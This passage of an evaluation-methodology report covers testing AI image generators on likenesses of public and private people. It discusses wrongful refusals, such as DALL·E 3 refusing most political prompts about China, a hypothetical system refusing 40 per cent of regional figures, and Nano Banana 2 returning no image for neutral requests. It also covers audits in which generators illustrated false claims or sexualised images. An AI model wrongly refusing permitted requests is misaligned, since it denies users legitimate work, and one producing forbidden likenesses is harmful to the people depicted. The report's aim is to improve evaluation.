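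OpenAI's September 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 covered two models, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and measured how often such pictures would have reached the user. For political prompts, the rate was 0.35 per cent with Sunburst and 0.71 per cent with Flare, compared with 1.06 per cent for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference from Images 2.0 in any category.

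These percentages fit a set of 282 political prompts, with one unsafe picture from Sunburst, two from Flare and three from Images 2.0. With so few unsafe pictures, Sunburst's true rate on prompts like these could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2 per cent. OpenAI used a test that considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. The test needs at least six such prompts, all favouring the same model, to give a significant result. Images 2.0 failed on only three prompts, so even a successor with no failures could not have been significantly better.

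In the miscellaneous group, which includes fabricated depictions of real people, 1.64 per cent of Sunburst's results and 1.53 per cent of Flare's were unsafe pictures that reached the user. The group covers too many subjects for these figures to show how well either model handled likenesses. The test also could not measure wrongful refusals, because every prompt was meant to produce a forbidden picture.

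Neither the Sora 2 document nor the Images 2.5 document measures whether the system judged a person's status correctly. Google publishes even less about likenesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) has detailed scores for picture quality, infographics and editing, but none for safety. It lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent, including harassment and sexually explicit material. Unauthorised or deceptive likenesses are not on the list, though some would count as harassment.

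### Audits by outsiders

Because outsiders can't see a system's internal judgements, they test it by sending requests and examining the results. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology leaders, at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Grok depicted all fifteen, and Meta's system refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including every candidate for mayor of New York, while Sora depicted people only through their own cameos.

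Grok and Meta's system both tried to draw one of the mayoral candidates, Zohran Mamdani, but got his face wrong. He had only recently become widely known, so the models had probably been trained on few pictures of him. His case is the closest the audit came to testing local or recent fame. Auditors also need more than two categories of outcome to record cases like this, because the systems permitted the request but didn't produce a likeness.

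NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, tests whether image generators will illustrate them. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims about health, politics, brands and other subjects. It illustrated all 30, including nine that involved public figures such as Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In one picture it added a real news presenter the prompt had not mentioned, so a test also has to check for real people nobody requested.

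The true success rate could be as low as about 66 per cent, because the nine successes came from only nine prompts. All 30 prompts also asked for something false, so a system that refused every request would have got a perfect result, even though it would have been useless to a cartoonist.

For *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) audited Sora 2 and obtained videos for 16 of 20 false claims. They left out six claims centred on named officials because OpenAI's policy already ruled out videos of public figures. Leaving them out made sense for a test of misinformation, but it removed most of the requests that depended on whether someone was a public figure.

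Earlier audits also concentrated on national leaders. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested two image generators with prompts about Joe Biden, Trump, Emmanuel Macron, Olaf Scholz and Ursula von der Leyen. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that Midjourney's safeguards failed in 40 per cent of cases and ChatGPT's in about 3 per cent. CCDH's *Political deepfakes are harming elections* (2024) describes a similar test of six voice-cloning tools, again with politicians. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested whether voice assistants would repeat false claims, but did not test imitation of real people.

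Some researchers have instead examined pictures that users had made. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 of Grok's images. About 6 per cent showed public figures, and roughly a third of those were political. The CCDH based its estimate of Grok's sexualised images, mentioned earlier, on a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

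Sampling pictures that users have generated shows what they use a system for, which invented prompts can't. But a refused request leaves no picture, so the sample contains no wrongful refusals. The count of public figures also depends on whom the person or software labelling the pictures recognises, so a regional film star could easily be counted as a private person.

Academic audits have included less famous faces without recording how famous they were. In *AI system behavior on images involving personal data and IP rights*, Muzychuk, Vysotska and colleagues uploaded nine European trademarks picturing men, women or children to four services and asked each service for two altered versions of each trademark. They got 71 pictures from 72 attempts and reported one refusal. Since they didn't record whether anyone in the trademarks was a public figure, the result can't show whether the services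 treated unknown people differently.

None of these audits was designed to compare locally famous people with nationally famous ones, and none included private people who share a name with someone famous. Models could therefore treat a regional film star very differently from the national leaders in the samples, and the published figures would not show it.

### Choosing the people

The developer could build a better test by choosing the people first and then writing the requests. It should choose them so that it can compare results by country, language, role and the date they became known. The set should include national politicians, local officials, entertainers, people known for one event, and people with no public role. It should also include people who became known before the model's training data end, people who became known later, and some whose fame has faded.

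Country and language can affect whether a model refuses a request. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) requested everyday scenes for 31 combinations of language and place. Their political prompts described roles, such as an opposition politician, without naming anyone. In January 2025 DALL·E 3 refused 72 per cent of the political prompts about mainland China and 50 per cent of those about Russia, but under 17 per cent of those about English-speaking settings. GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April 2026, had no major differences of this kind, and Google's Imagen refused nothing.

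Each combination had only 20 political prompts, though the researchers ran each prompt repeatedly with DALL·E 3. The gap is still large enough to matter. The system would often have refused a cartoonist working in Chinese before it had any particular politician to assess.

The developer should not ask an AI model to suggest the people because, as with GPT-4's prompts for DALL·E 3, a model is unlikely to nominate those with only local fame. Registers of officeholders, local newspapers and regional film listings would supply better candidates. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) used a model to nominate public figures and then verified them against Wikidata, but that was adequate for its purpose, which was to test whether models see what is really in a famous picture.

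The method Alper and colleagues used to build their dataset is useful for choosing among the candidates. A random draw from Wikipedia would contain few very famous people, so they divided the range of page views into bands and drew people evenly from each. However, 938 of their 1,269 people were white, and a status test should count page views in each person's own language.

**Namesakes** need special attention because most test sets avoid them. Alper and colleagues dropped Wikipedia pages whose titles carry a label such as "(actor)", which editors usually add when several people share a name. A status test needs those names. For each one, the developer could pair a public figure, such as a councillor, with a private person of the same name, such as the user's colleague, and write matching requests that make clear which person the user means. The system passes only if it gets both right,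 because one that merely recognises the name would give the same answer to both requests.

The private person in each pair must be a volunteer or fictional, because a test shouldn't create unwanted pictures of people who never agreed to take part. The same goes for people known from a single clip. The developer could invent an incident, write news stories about it, and give the system a closed search tool that finds those stories, instead of reviving a painful incident from a real person's life.

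Invented people also serve as controls. *CivicBench* (2026), which tests software for detecting generated political video, uses invented politicians, parties and countries. Some of its prompts contain no political words, others name an official and a role, and others add an election. A likeness test could request cartoons of invented mayors in the same way. The policy on likenesses gives no reason to refuse these requests, because the cartoons depict no real person.

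Suppose a system refuses 30 per cent of requests for cartoons of real mayors in one country. If it also refuses 28 per cent of requests for cartoons of invented mayors there, it is probably reacting to the country or the topic. If it refuses only 2 per cent of the requests for invented mayors, the problem is more likely to be how it identifies or classifies the real ones. The developer would have to fix these two faults in different ways.

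### Deciding the right answer

Every test request needs a correct answer, and a model shouldn't supply it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) used a model to remove photos of private people from a dataset, with instructions that let it keep well-known figures it could "reasonably recognize or name". This may be a practical way to clean a large dataset, but a test of public-figure status labelled this way would mark a wrong answer as correct whenever the labelling model and the system under test both failed to recognise a public figure.

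As in training, the developer should ask local raters whether they recognise the person. Twenty raters are enough in clear cases. If 18 of the 20 recognise the star, the true share in the region is probably between 68 and 99 per cent, well above half. If 12 do, the share could be from 36 to 81 per cent, so the developer needs more raters to tell whether most people know the star. For the mayor, a public record of the office is better evidence than any survey.

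The developer then applies its written policy to these facts. The test should include pairs of requests like those the previous section proposed for training, such as the mayor at work and the mayor at a family party.

Someone also has to classify each response, which might be a refusal, a recognisable likeness, a picture of a stranger, or an offer of an invented character instead. Raters from the region should judge resemblance, because face-matching software's results match people's judgements less closely for some groups' faces than for others.

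Refusals can be hard to spot automatically. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of requests, including a neutral one about a bartender taking an order. The rate was 44 per cent for prompts about race and 19 per cent for prompts about professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had an overall rate of 0.3 per cent. A grader that ignored missing images would have left out about a fifth of Nano Banana 2's results.

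Automatic graders can also mistake an ordinary answer for a refusal. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of text models, researchers read all 67 answers that a simple filter had flagged in one dataset and found 63 refusals. They gave a plausible range of 85 to 98 per cent for the filter's precision. A developer should check a sample of its likeness results in the same way, including some the grader did not flag.

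### A good average and a bad result

Suppose a developer tests its system on requests for cartoons of 1,000 people. The policy permits the 750 cartoons of public figures and forbids the 250 of private people. The last column gives the range in which the true error rate probably lies, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

| Group | People | Correct answer | Mistakes | Error rate | Probable range |
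|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally known figures | 700 | Draw | 7 | 1% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Regional figures | 50 | Draw | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Private people | 250 | Refuse | 10 | 4% | 2.2–7.2% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 37 | 3.7% | 2.7–5.1% |

The system refuses two in every five cartoons of regional figures like the mayor and the film star, but this is visible only in the row for regional figures. Its overall accuracy of 96.3 per cent makes it seem ready for release. Reporting the two errors separately doesn't show the problem either, since the wrongful refusal rate is 27 ÷ 750, or 3.6 per cent, and the wrongful allowance rate is 4 per cent.

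The average looks good because regional figures make up only 5 per cent of the test. In the star's home region, they might account for 65 of every 100 requests, with 10 for nationally known figures and 25 for private people. At the error rates in the table, the same system would be only about 73 per cent accurate there.

Ranking systems by overall accuracy could also lead the developer to choose the wrong one. A rival system might make 21 mistakes on nationally known figures, 8 on regional ones and 10 on private people. Its accuracy would be 96.1 per cent, slightly lower than the first system's, but it would refuse only 16 per cent of the regional figures. A developer with users in many countries should probably prefer it.

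The sample of 50 is large enough to show that something is wrong, but too small to measure it precisely. If the test had included only five regional figures and the system had refused two, the estimate would still be 40 per cent, but the probable range would run from 5 to 85 per cent. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number of people a group needs is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

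With *p* = 0.4, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 93 people in the group, and a margin of five points requires about 369. Twelve groups of 93 would total 1,116 people, slightly fewer than Alper and colleagues collected. A large developer could afford a test of this size, though the local raters would add to the cost.

Asking about the same person repeatedly doesn't help much, so it is better to test more people with fewer requests for each. If the 50 requests had been five each for ten regional figures, a system that failed to recognise one of them would probably have got all five requests for that person wrong. The result would be nearly as uncertain as one based on a single request for each of the ten.

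The developer should therefore publish both error rates for every group, with their ranges, and set a limit for the worst group as well as the average. For instance, it might require that no group's wrongful refusal rate exceed 10 per cent. The first system would clearly fail. The rival's rate of 16 per cent would fail too, but it is based on 50 people and is close enough to the limit that the developer ought to test more regional figures before deciding.

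### Testing again after elections

A test of who counts as a public figure goes out of date as people's status changes. Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in February 2026 with training knowledge that ended in January 2025. At release, the system could have treated anyone who first took office during those 13 months as a private person unless it looked them up.

A developer can use elections to measure how quickly its system catches up with changes in who is a public figure. It could choose 100 local offices that are up for election and, a week before the vote, test requests for likenesses of the current holders and their main challengers. It would then repeat the requests when the winners take office, again a month after that, and after each model update.

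Under the rules suggested earlier, the model should start allowing cartoons of a new mayor about running the town, and keep allowing cartoons of a defeated mayor about past decisions. For people known from one event, the developer can schedule a test for the date when they become private again under the policy.

If 40 of the 100 offices change hands, the developer can use the other 60 as a comparison. Mayors who kept their seats have the same status as before the election, so if the system starts refusing cartoons of them, the developer should check whether a recent update to the model or its filters is responsible.
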